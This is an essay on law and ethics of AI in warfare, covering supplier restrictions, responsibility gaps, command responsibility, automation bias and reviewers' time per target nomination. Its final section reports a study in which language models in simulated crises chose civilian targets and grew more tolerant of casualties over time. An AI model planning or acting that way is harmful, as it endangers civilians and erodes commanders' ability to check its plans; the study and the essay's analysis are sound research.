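The department could test Anthropic's claim that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. It could run Claude, its competitors and trained crews through the same simulated engagements, with surrendering soldiers, jammed sensors and a civilian bus near the target, and count how often each attacks something it should not. If the models did as well as the crews, the claim would fail, and Anthropic would have to defend its restriction on its values alone. If the models did much worse, commanders would have their own reason not to use them this way, and the supplier's restriction would matter little. The results would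 go out of date with each new model, which is an argument for tying any such restriction to a model version and a test score.

Congress could decide by statute whether the government should be allowed to use AI to build profiles of its own citizens, a question no test can answer. If Congress debated the practice and expressly allowed it, a company that kept its restriction would have a much weaker case than Anthropic had in February 2026, when it complained that lawmakers had not yet considered the matter.

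Congress or the department could also set general rules for supplier conditions. A reasonable set would require the supplier to disclose every limit before the contract is signed, including any built into the model, and to word each one so that an officer can apply it without a lawyer. The supplier could not add limits during the contract and would have to help with the handover if it left. Nobody would have to ask the company's permission during an operation. Anthropic's conduct would have met some of these rules, since the department knew about both restrictions from the start and the company offered to help with a transition. The telephone exception would have broken the rule about permission during an operation, and "lethal autonomous warfare" would have needed a definition that the warship's captain could use.

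## Whether command responsibility reaches harm done through AI

A contract can settle what a military may do with an AI system, but not who is criminally liable if the system's errors kill civilians. Many philosophers and lawyers fear that often nobody will be, which they call a responsibility gap. Their opponents reply that whoever orders an attack is responsible for it, whatever the weapon, and that most of the supposed gap comes from misreading the law.

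Suppose tests show that a targeting system's nominations are right nine times out of ten, and a commander approves strikes on 200 people it has nominated. She should expect about 20 of them to be civilians. It is not obvious whether she or anyone else has committed a crime.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. If a man burns his house down with a candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

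A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement, because neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias gives mild examples, such as an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. He argues that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly blamed for what they do. He concludes that society must either give them up, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

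*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, or if it learned to do something they never intended. The officer who launched it is not to blame if the machine really chose the target itself, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, partly because families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody to answer for a death, but considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically does so.

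Sparrow's conclusion depends on the machine making choices in a strong sense. He accepts that if "autonomy" means only that people cannot always predict a weapon's behaviour, using that weapon may be like firing long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow also accepts that a maker who discloses a limitation passes responsibility to those who deploy the system anyway. Both points apply to the commander with 200 nominations, who knows from the tests to expect about 20 to be wrong, though she cannot tell which.

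Somebody also chose that error rate, at least in part. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it very unlikely to miss a tumour but more likely to raise false alarms. People make a similar choice before an attack when they set a targeting system's threshold for labelling someone a fighter, since a lower threshold identifies more fighters but also mislabels more civilians. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, cite a source who said the numbers produced by Israel's Lavender system kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar".

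Sparrow thinks a version of his problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile is relying on a program's classification of what the icon represents. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command solves the problem, because a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among its members. The reply is convincing as an account of moral responsibility, but a criminal conviction requires more, because prosecutors have to prove the elements of a crime against a particular person.

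### A weapon as a subordinate

The legal argument starts from the rule that war crimes require a wilful act. *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases. Zamani adds that intent, knowledge or recklessness will be especially hard to prove if the machine misread its sensors or malfunctioned.

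Command responsibility punishes superiors for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias suggest treating an autonomous weapon as the subordinate. A commander can direct the weapon, confine it to an area or a period, replace it and withdraw it, much as she can with troops. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects this suggestion after examining the elements of the doctrine.

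The first obstacle is that command responsibility requires a superior and a subordinate. Commanders direct, limit and withdraw all their weapons, but this does not make a weapon a subordinate. The relationship depends on effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. The judges who tried the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba at the International Criminal Court (ICC) listed signs of such control, including the power to promote, discipline and investigate members of a force. (Appeals judges later overturned his conviction for other reasons.) A commander can reprogram a weapon or switch it off, but she cannot discipline it or hand it over to a prosecutor. Spadaro concludes that she therefore lacks the kind of control the doctrine requires.

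The doctrine also requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which normally takes a guilty mind, and a machine that kills a civilian has none. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the outward act is enough. They compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse such as diminished mental capacity, whose act is still unlawful and whose superior may still be liable. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptions for people who can normally form intent, which a machine never can. If courts dropped the requirement of a guilty subordinate, they would be convicting superiors even though no one had committed the underlying crime.

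The knowledge requirement is also a problem, since a superior must have known, or had reason to know, about the subordinate's crime. If there was no crime, there was none to know about. Even if a court could get past this problem, a system that acts at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out. A commander can fulfil the preventive part of the duty to take necessary and reasonable measures by testing or withdrawing a weapon, but she can never fulfil the part about punishment.

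Spadaro's case is persuasive, but command responsibility still applies between human superiors and subordinates. If an officer uses a targeting system to kill someone he knows to be a civilian, his superior must try to prevent the crime or see that it is punished, just as if he had used a rifle. But if the officer honestly believes a wrong output, he has probably committed no crime, so his superior has no subordinate's crime to answer for, even if she gave him an unreliable system and too little time to check it. The same applies to the superior of a programmer who made an honest mistake.

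### What the commander knew about 200 strikes

The commander in the example approved the strikes herself, so the charge would concern her own attacks. For simplicity, everyone wrongly nominated in the example is a civilian who has taken no part in the fighting, and every strike kills the person nominated.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 nominations are right is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. The commander can therefore be practically certain that she will kill some civilians, even though she is 90% confident that the target of any single strike is a fighter.

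The ICC's statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges held that the statute's general knowledge requirement, when applied to a future event, means virtual certainty that the event will happen. The commander was virtually certain that some of the 200 strikes would hit civilians, but not that any particular strike would. A prosecutor would want the court to treat the 200 strikes as one attack, while the commander's lawyers would argue that each strike was a separate attack.

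Her lawyers probably have the better argument. In each strike she aimed at a person she believed to be a fighter, and knowing that some of those beliefs must be false is different from aiming at civilians. Otherwise, every general in a long war would be a war criminal, since they all know that troops will sometimes shoot the wrong person. Knowing the error rate therefore does not by itself amount to knowing of a crime.

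The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges had a similar worry in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. They wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" for guilt. The sentence comes from their discussion of ordering crimes, although Malik and colleagues present it as part of the ruling on command responsibility. For ordering, the judges required awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order. A one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian is not low. But a mistaken killing is a crime only if someone had a guilty mind, so the result still depends on which mental states count.

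The commander is most at risk of liability for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. According to the Red Cross commentary that Spadaro cites, "wilfully" attacking civilians under Additional Protocol I includes doing so recklessly. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that reading when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo.

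A court applying this standard would have to ask why she took the risk. She had a strong reason to act on imperfect information if the 200 people seemed to be rocket crews preparing to fire on a city within the hour. With the same error rate, her reason was much weaker if they were low-ranking members of an armed group asleep at home, whom her staff could have checked the next day.

Negligence is a lower standard still, since a negligent commander may never have noticed a risk that a reasonable commander would have seen. The ICC's statute allows something close to negligence with the phrase "should have known", but only for crimes by a commander's subordinates. The court can therefore hold a commander to a stricter standard for her subordinates' crimes than for her own strikes.

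| Standard | Where it applies | The 200 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The ICC's crime of directing attacks against civilians | Probably absent, because she aimed at people she took for fighters |
| Knowledge | The ICC's general rule, which its judges read as virtual certainty | Present for the group, absent for any one strike |
| Recklessness | Wilful attacks on civilians under Additional Protocol I, and some national laws | Depends on her reasons for taking the risk |
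| Negligence | The ICC's rule on military commanders, for subordinates' crimes | Does not cover her own strikes |
| Duty to take precautions | Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Breached if she skipped a feasible check, but the breach alone is no international crime |

An average can also leave out what she knew. Suppose the system gives each nomination a score, and tests have shown the scores to be accurate. Of 200 nominations, half score 99% and half score 81%, so she should expect one error in the first hundred and 19 in the second. If she saw the scores and approved all 200 in the same way, she knew that nearly all of the errors would be in the second hundred.

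Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough, but Britain declared when it joined that the doubt must be substantial. On that reading, a nearly one-in-five chance that the person is a civilian would be difficult to dismiss, while a one-in-a-hundred chance probably would not count.

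If the error rate were high enough, a court might stop believing that she was aiming at fighters at all. The judges in Galić's case accepted that indiscriminate attacks can be evidence of an intention to attack civilians. If 140 of the 200 nominations were wrong and she knew it, a court could fairly easily infer that intention. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable (*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, 2025).

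### The duty to check and the state's liability

The duty to take precautions, which includes making every feasible check on a target, does not depend on what the commander intended. Spadaro notes that violating this duty is not an international crime in itself but can make the state responsible.

Suppose half an hour of drone footage is usually enough to tell whether a nominee is a fighter. Checking the hundred lower-scoring nominees would take 50 hours of footage, which five drones could collect in ten hours. If these checks caught 15 of the 19 errors, the expected number of civilians killed would fall from 20 to five. A commander who had the drones and the time but did not use them would very probably have broken the rule. Her state could owe reparation for the deaths even if no court could convict her.

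Checks like these also determine which error rate matters. Scharf and Bazzy repeat press reports that Lavender was wrong in up to a tenth of cases and that officers reviewed its output only briefly. By contrast, an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, says the Israeli military uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which staff corroborate the information and legal advisers review the attack. If that description is accurate, a tenth of the system's nominations may have been wrong but a much smaller share of the strikes. A court would need the error rate after review, which neither account gives.

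State responsibility avoids several of the problems in a criminal trial. Malik and colleagues explain that, under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, the conduct of a state's organs is the state's own conduct. If a military command fields the system, the conduct is still the state's even when software selected the target. They criticise writers who rely instead on Article 8, which concerns groups outside the government. It requires proof that the state controlled the particular operation, a harder test that is unnecessary for a state's own army. Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so the victims' lawyers need not identify the officer at fault.

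To have a right to compensation from the state, the families of civilians killed in a strike must show that the state broke a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who made every feasible check, but still killed five civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake, violated the law of war. If not, the families have no legal right to compensation from the state. Even if there was a violation, another state usually has to bring the international claim, and the families' own government may not want to.

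### Deciding before the machine acts

With an autonomous weapon, the commander makes the last human decision earlier, but she still decides to attack, so the gap need not widen. Suppose that instead of approving every strike by name, she releases 200 loitering munitions over a road, and that they recognise military lorries with the same 90% accuracy. Her duties of precaution apply when she authorises the release, and a court would examine what she knew at that point.

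The main change is that nobody may be able to correct an error after launch, so she has to do more beforehand. She should find out what other vehicles use the road, at what hours, and whether the tests included similar ones. If farmers drive lorries to market on it every morning, she could release the munitions at night or choose a different road.

Malik and colleagues accept that placing responsibility at the moment of authorisation settles the question of state responsibility, because the officials who authorise a weapon are organs of the state. They deny that it proves a commander's guilt, because knowing what a system could do is different from knowing that a crime is about to be committed. They are right about a commander's liability for other people's crimes, but their argument is weaker when she launches the attack herself, because the question is then how much risk to civilians she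 knowingly accepted.

James Kraska, a scholar of military law, has proposed another reply, "command accountability", which is wider than command responsibility. Spadaro describes it as reflecting the culture of armed forces and including administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. Under this approach, a commander who ignored the low scores could lose her post, like a ship's captain after a collision, even if a prosecutor could not prove recklessness.

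Command accountability works well when a commander uses a system with a known error rate, because an army can reasonably remove her for poor judgement without showing that she had a guilty mind. Its weakness is that the army decides whether to use it. If her superiors told her they wanted 200 strikes by morning, they are unlikely to punish her for skipping the checks, and they may bear more of the blame than she does.

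### After the first mistakes

Command responsibility becomes more useful once people learn what is going wrong. Spadaro argues that a weapon's first malfunction may involve no crime, because the operator did not expect it, but the malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice about later uses.

Suppose the commander has stopped approving strikes herself and left the last 150 to a junior officer. A review of the first 50 finds that five of the dead were taxi drivers, whom the system mistook for fighters because they carried fighters as passengers and made calls from the same places. It also finds 12 more taxi drivers on the remaining list. If the officer approves strikes on them without further checks, it will be very hard for him to claim an honest mistake. If the commander has read the review and lets him go ahead, a prosecutor can charge him with the attacks and her with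 failing to prevent them.

The errors in this version are no longer independent. The commander can infer little about any one person from a general error rate of 10%, but she can infer a good deal about 12 of them from a known pattern. Machine errors tend to follow patterns in the training data, so reviews of past strikes may often reveal a pattern of this kind. Spadaro suggests that a superior who learns of one might have to order the system taken out of use until engineers have corrected the fault. She also derives duties that arise earlier from the case law, such as training operators to recognise malfunctions and obtaining reports on attacks made with the system.

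A headquarters that never reviews its strikes will not receive such a warning. That could protect its commander under the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule, but less easily under the ICC's "should have known" standard. Scharf and Bazzy are right to stress the duty to seek out reasonably available information.

### Human error and machine error

Heller, a professor at the University of Copenhagen who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that soldiers who kill civilians by mistake are not war criminals. If a soldier attacks a vehicle that he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank, or fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions, criminal law does not punish him. On Heller's view, a responsibility gap for autonomous weapons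 is worrying only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets.

Bo agrees that a gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. It exists partly because the law concentrates on intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to investigate unintended harm. She also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors, since armed forces mostly use AI and people together and publish few figures on how often their people are wrong. She cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in ordinary targeting. The analyst blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. Everyone involved can believe that the fault was someone else's, and an AI system gives them one more thing to blame.

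In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that every weapon and every soldier has an error rate. If a machine's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than people's predictable errors, he sees no moral argument against using it. But he says the state must prove that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the particular kind of combat. He thinks weapons could meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city.

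Heller and Bo are partly answering different questions. Suppose that human analysts would have been wrong about 30 of the 200 people. Heller then has a good reason for using the system, because it would spare ten civilians. But the comparison does not excuse the commander from checks that would spare another 15, or settle how a court should treat her if she skipped them. Bo's objection is strongest here, because habitually comparing machines with fallible soldiers could make every avoidable death look acceptable as long as the total fell.

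AI may make prosecution easier in one respect. Armies rarely measure how often their analysts are wrong, so a commander who relies on them can usually say that she had no reason to doubt them. A tested system has a measured error rate, which is evidence of what she knew. But as Bo notes, accuracy on test data may not carry over to new conditions. If the system is right only seven times in ten in an unfamiliar district, 60 of the 200 will be civilians. The commander knew from the tests of a risk to only 20, so a court could hold her responsible for the harm to the other 40 only if it found that she should have questioned the tests.

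Bo expects prosecutors to shift towards failures of supervision, and courts to shift from direct intent towards awareness of risk. She also sees a danger that they will hold the wrong person responsible. As automation took over more of the flying, investigators kept blaming pilots for accidents the pilots had less and less power to prevent. Military courts could make the same mistake with the officer at the screen.

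### Proposed repairs

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to monitor them in use and "train" them, meaning have them properly designed and tested. Programmers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too, since they shape which people the system nominates. The "should have known" standard would then apply, and Scharf and Bazzy hope it would encourage everyone involved to learn how the system fails.

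The duties are sensible, but command responsibility is poorly suited to imposing them. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent and that only humans can be disciplined, so an AI subordinate commits no crime and its superior cannot punish it. Calling a programmer a commander also stretches the word a long way, because a programmer usually cannot stop a strike or discipline anybody. The duty to take precautions already requires most of what they ask of the commander with 200 nominations. Their proposal would turn some breaches of that duty into crimes, which is a large change to make by analogy. States could instead make that change openly by writing a new offence.

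Their other proposal relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons to the attackers. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to a risky AI system could likewise be accessories to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator". But the rule the court applied to Katanga requires a group of people with a common criminal purpose. The example has no such group, only a headquarters that tries to hit fighters and sometimes fails. The rule would apply to an engineer who kept a system running for a unit he knew meant to kill civilians.

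Scharf and Bazzy argue more successfully against strict liability, which would convict people without proof of any fault. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have defended strict liability by citing a Yugoslavia tribunal doctrine under which members of a joint criminal plan answer for its foreseeable consequences. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine required the crimes to be foreseeable, that the ICC has never used it, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it.

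Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" against commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems or fail to prevent their use. A commander could escape liability by showing due diligence. The commander in the example would have to produce the test results, explain why she thought they applied to this district, and show what she did about the lower scores. The proposal addresses a real difficulty, since the military holds nearly all the evidence and prosecutors may be unable to explain why a system named someone.

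This presumption would conflict with the ICC's statute. Article 67 gives the accused the right not to bear a reversed burden of proof, and recklessness is not enough for most of the court's crimes. States would therefore have to amend the statute on both points, which they are unlikely to do. Cho's idea would be easier to defend outside criminal law. An army could require any commander who uses such a system to show due diligence or lose her command, and a civil court could require a ministry of defence to show due diligence too.

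Crootof proposes that states pay compensation for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted wilfully. She borrows the idea of a tort, a wrong for which the law awards compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. In the example, the families of all 20 civilians could have a claim, including those of the five whom careful checks would have missed. States would also have a financial reason to buy better systems and to test them.

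This proposal seems the best of the proposed remedies, because it compensates victims without requiring a court to find someone guilty when perhaps no one is. It would also remove the disagreement about honest mistakes. But it needs states willing to be bound and a body to hear the claims, and the states that use these weapons most would pay the most. A rich state might also treat compensation as a routine expense. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch, found large obstacles in civil as well as criminal law. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that republished it, notes the report's warning that even a successful case might neither deter future harm nor give victims a sense of justice. War torts would therefore work better alongside prosecutions than in place of them.

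### Which gaps are real

Some of the alleged gaps in responsibility come from looking for it in the wrong place. A machine's inability to commit a crime matters only if the machine is treated as the commander's subordinate. A person who uses a machine to attack people she knows to be civilians is still responsible, just as she would be if she used a rifle. The state may still be responsible even when no one has committed a crime.

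Known error rates do leave an accountability gap, at least at the ICC. A commander can accept 20 civilian deaths when she could have reduced them to five, and still lack the intent or near-certainty that the court requires about any one of them. Acting on a bad informant's list could create the same gap without AI. AI makes the gap more important because a system can nominate far more targets than an informant can, and because people can calculate the expected number of deaths in advance.

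The doctrine also leaves a gap higher in the chain of command. A general who chooses an unreliable system and sets an impossible pace may cause junior officers to make honest but fatal mistakes. Because those mistakes are not crimes, he is not liable under command responsibility, although he did more than any of the officers to cause the deaths. Prosecutors could still charge him with a wilful attack if he knew enough about the risk, but they would have to connect his choice of system or pace with particular strikes. A new offence of recklessly fielding a targeting system would fit his conduct better than any reading of the current doctrine.

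When people are killed despite every feasible check, the problem for their families is a lack of compensation rather than a lack of someone to blame. Convicting someone would be unjust to the accused and would not necessarily bring the families any money.

### What a first prosecution would settle

When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. A first trial could show whether judges assess strikes individually or as a group, whether they accept a test result as proof of what a commander knew, and how much of a classified system a military must disclose. If only one side is allowed to see the training data, a fair trial will be difficult whatever the legal standard.

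Much of a commander's legal exposure would depend on where the trial took place. Commanders could learn little from an ICC judgment on virtual certainty about their liability in a country that punishes reckless attacks. A national military court could convict an officer of neglecting her duty without deciding whether she had committed a war crime. Neither court could introduce a scheme like Crootof's, which needs legislation or a treaty.

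A sensible prosecutor would also begin with the taxi drivers rather than the 200 approvals. Their case is easier because the commander had a written warning about a specific error and let the strikes continue. A conviction on those facts would confirm that existing law applies to AI once someone is on notice. It would leave open what a commander owes to the first five drivers, who died before anyone noticed the pattern.

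## Whether the person who approves an AI recommendation really decides

An officer can approve an AI recommendation with one click. If the officer cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, this approval puts the officer's name on the record without adding any judgement. Yet courts, defence ministries and people who equate sovereignty with lawful authority all look to the officer who approved a strike and assume that this officer made a decision.

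On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from campaign groups, think tanks and a university, and none representing the armed forces.

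Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had told a House subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war against Iran and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two timing claims probably describe different steps. He gave no figure for how long a person examined each target, though that would be the best test of the witnesses' warning.

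### What a reviewer needs

Human Rights Watch's briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law assumes a decision maker has the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. In practice, a reviewer needs enough time, information from outside the system, knowledge of how the system fails, and freedom to reject its recommendation.

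Suppose a model nominates a man as a target because his phone is often close to the phones of known fighters. He repairs phones, and fighters are among his customers. A reviewer who has three minutes and the model's summary can confirm only that the phones were close together. To find the mistake, she has to know that the model treats contact with fighters as membership, and she needs a source outside the phone data, such as drone footage of his shop. She also has to be able to say no. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification to a colonel, a tired officer will tend to approve.

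More time does not help a reviewer who can see only the data that caused the system's error. Better explanations of a model's output may not help much either, because these systems are opaque partly due to military and commercial secrecy and poor documentation, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Over-reliance on the AI resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

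Those participants were civilians. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by three features of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then had to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they answered, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

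In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and civilians an 18.2% chance. As a commander would want, cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

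Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they trust bad advice. The 45% is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44%). If they counted all of those rounds, many of the "rejections" were cadets keeping an answer that the AI agreed with. The same problem would make automation bias look rarer than it was, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it.

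The cadets also worked in conditions that favour good judgement, apart from the time limit. They answered before they saw the advice, could check it against a picture, and faced no consequences for rejecting it. An officer at a targeting screen may see the machine's recommendation before forming a view. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it.

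If the cadets' 8.3% rate applied to the earlier example of 200 nominations with 20 errors, reviewers would approve one or two of the errors. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60 to 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. At that rate, reviewers would approve 12 to 16 of the errors.

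Some of this spread probably comes from differences in who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. This gives some reason to expect less automation bias from trained officers than from the public.

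A more accurate machine can also make its reviewers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 nominations and its wary reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A more accurate system is wrong in only 30, but its reviewers trust it more and catch only six, so 24 get through. The more accurate system then does more harm, even though tests of the software alone would favour it.

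### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation that people approved AI recommendations without exercising judgement concerns Israel's Lavender system. +972 Magazine's report relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many of a militant's characteristics they matched, and at one point listed up to 37,000 people.

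Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes claims that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the machine's target lists without requiring them to find out why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to confirm that the target was male, and often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to the article, officers knew that about 10% of the identifications were errors.

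The army replied that the output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The accounts could be partly compatible if some officers glanced at the list and others checked more carefully before a strike. Only the army's records could show how often officers made the more careful check.

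If the sources are right, lack of time is a poor explanation for such a brief check. Checking 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 officers working eight-hour days could finish in eight days. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Ten minutes might not have been enough to find all of them, but confirming only that a target was male could not identify any of the men listed by mistake.

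The officers in this account also differ from the usual case of automation bias, because they knew that the machine made mistakes and reportedly had permission not to look for them. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction between an operator who trusts a machine too much and an institution that tells people to do so through its procedures. Training may help the operator, but only different orders from superiors would change the procedures.

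### Minutes for each nomination

American plans involve far more targets than staffs used to handle. *Defense Command and Control*, by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports that a targeting team from the army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and that officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. A colonel quoted in Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) called 1,500 a day "beyond the human scope" and said the answer was AI and automation. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models.

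Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each spend eight hours a day checking nominations. Together they have 9,600 minutes a day, divided equally among that day's nominations. Suppose also that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that each minute of checking gives a reviewer a 10% chance of finding the fault if they have not already found it. The chance of missing it after *t* minutes is then 0.9^*t*.

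| Nominations a day | Time for each | Chance of catching an error | Wrong nominations | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2 hours 55 minutes | Almost 100% | 5 or 6 | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 9 minutes 36 seconds | 64% | 100 | 36 |
| 1,500 | 6 minutes 24 seconds | 49% | 150 | 76 |
| 5,000 | 1 minute 55 seconds | 18% | 500 | 408 |

A fivefold increase in nominations, from 1,000 to 5,000, produces an elevenfold increase in missed errors, because there are more errors to find and less time to find each one. At 20 seconds per nomination, the chance of catching an error would be under 4%. The 10% figure is invented, and real reviewers may be quicker or slower. They would also get tired, and they couldn't find some errors from the machine's data alone, however long they had. Both problems would make the results worse than those in the table.

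However, not every nomination leads to a strike. The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) put the number of targets struck by 13 April at more than 13,000, an average of nearly 300 a day. Twenty reviewers who looked only at those targets could have spent about half an hour on each. The Pentagon has many more than 20 people available, so the totals do not show that reviewers had no time to think. But strikes come in bursts, and on some nights reviewers may have had only a minute per target.

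Manson's account of one user is more worrying than the totals. She described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is only one case, but research on accurate automation would predict his shift from doubt to habit.

### When the machine proposes the plan

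A reviewer can sometimes check a misidentified lorry against a photograph, but a plan is harder to check because several plans may be defensible. Armed forces have begun to use language models to suggest plans. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models chose actions for nations in conflict over several turns. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian targets and scored the civilian casualties their choices implied.

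All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Whoever picks a headquarters' AI model may therefore influence how much civilian harm its plans involve before a commander sees them.

The models' tolerance for harm also increased as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who compared each plan only with the previous one might see a series of small increases and approve them all. If the commander instead compared every plan with a limit fixed at the start, the overall increase of two-thirds would be obvious.

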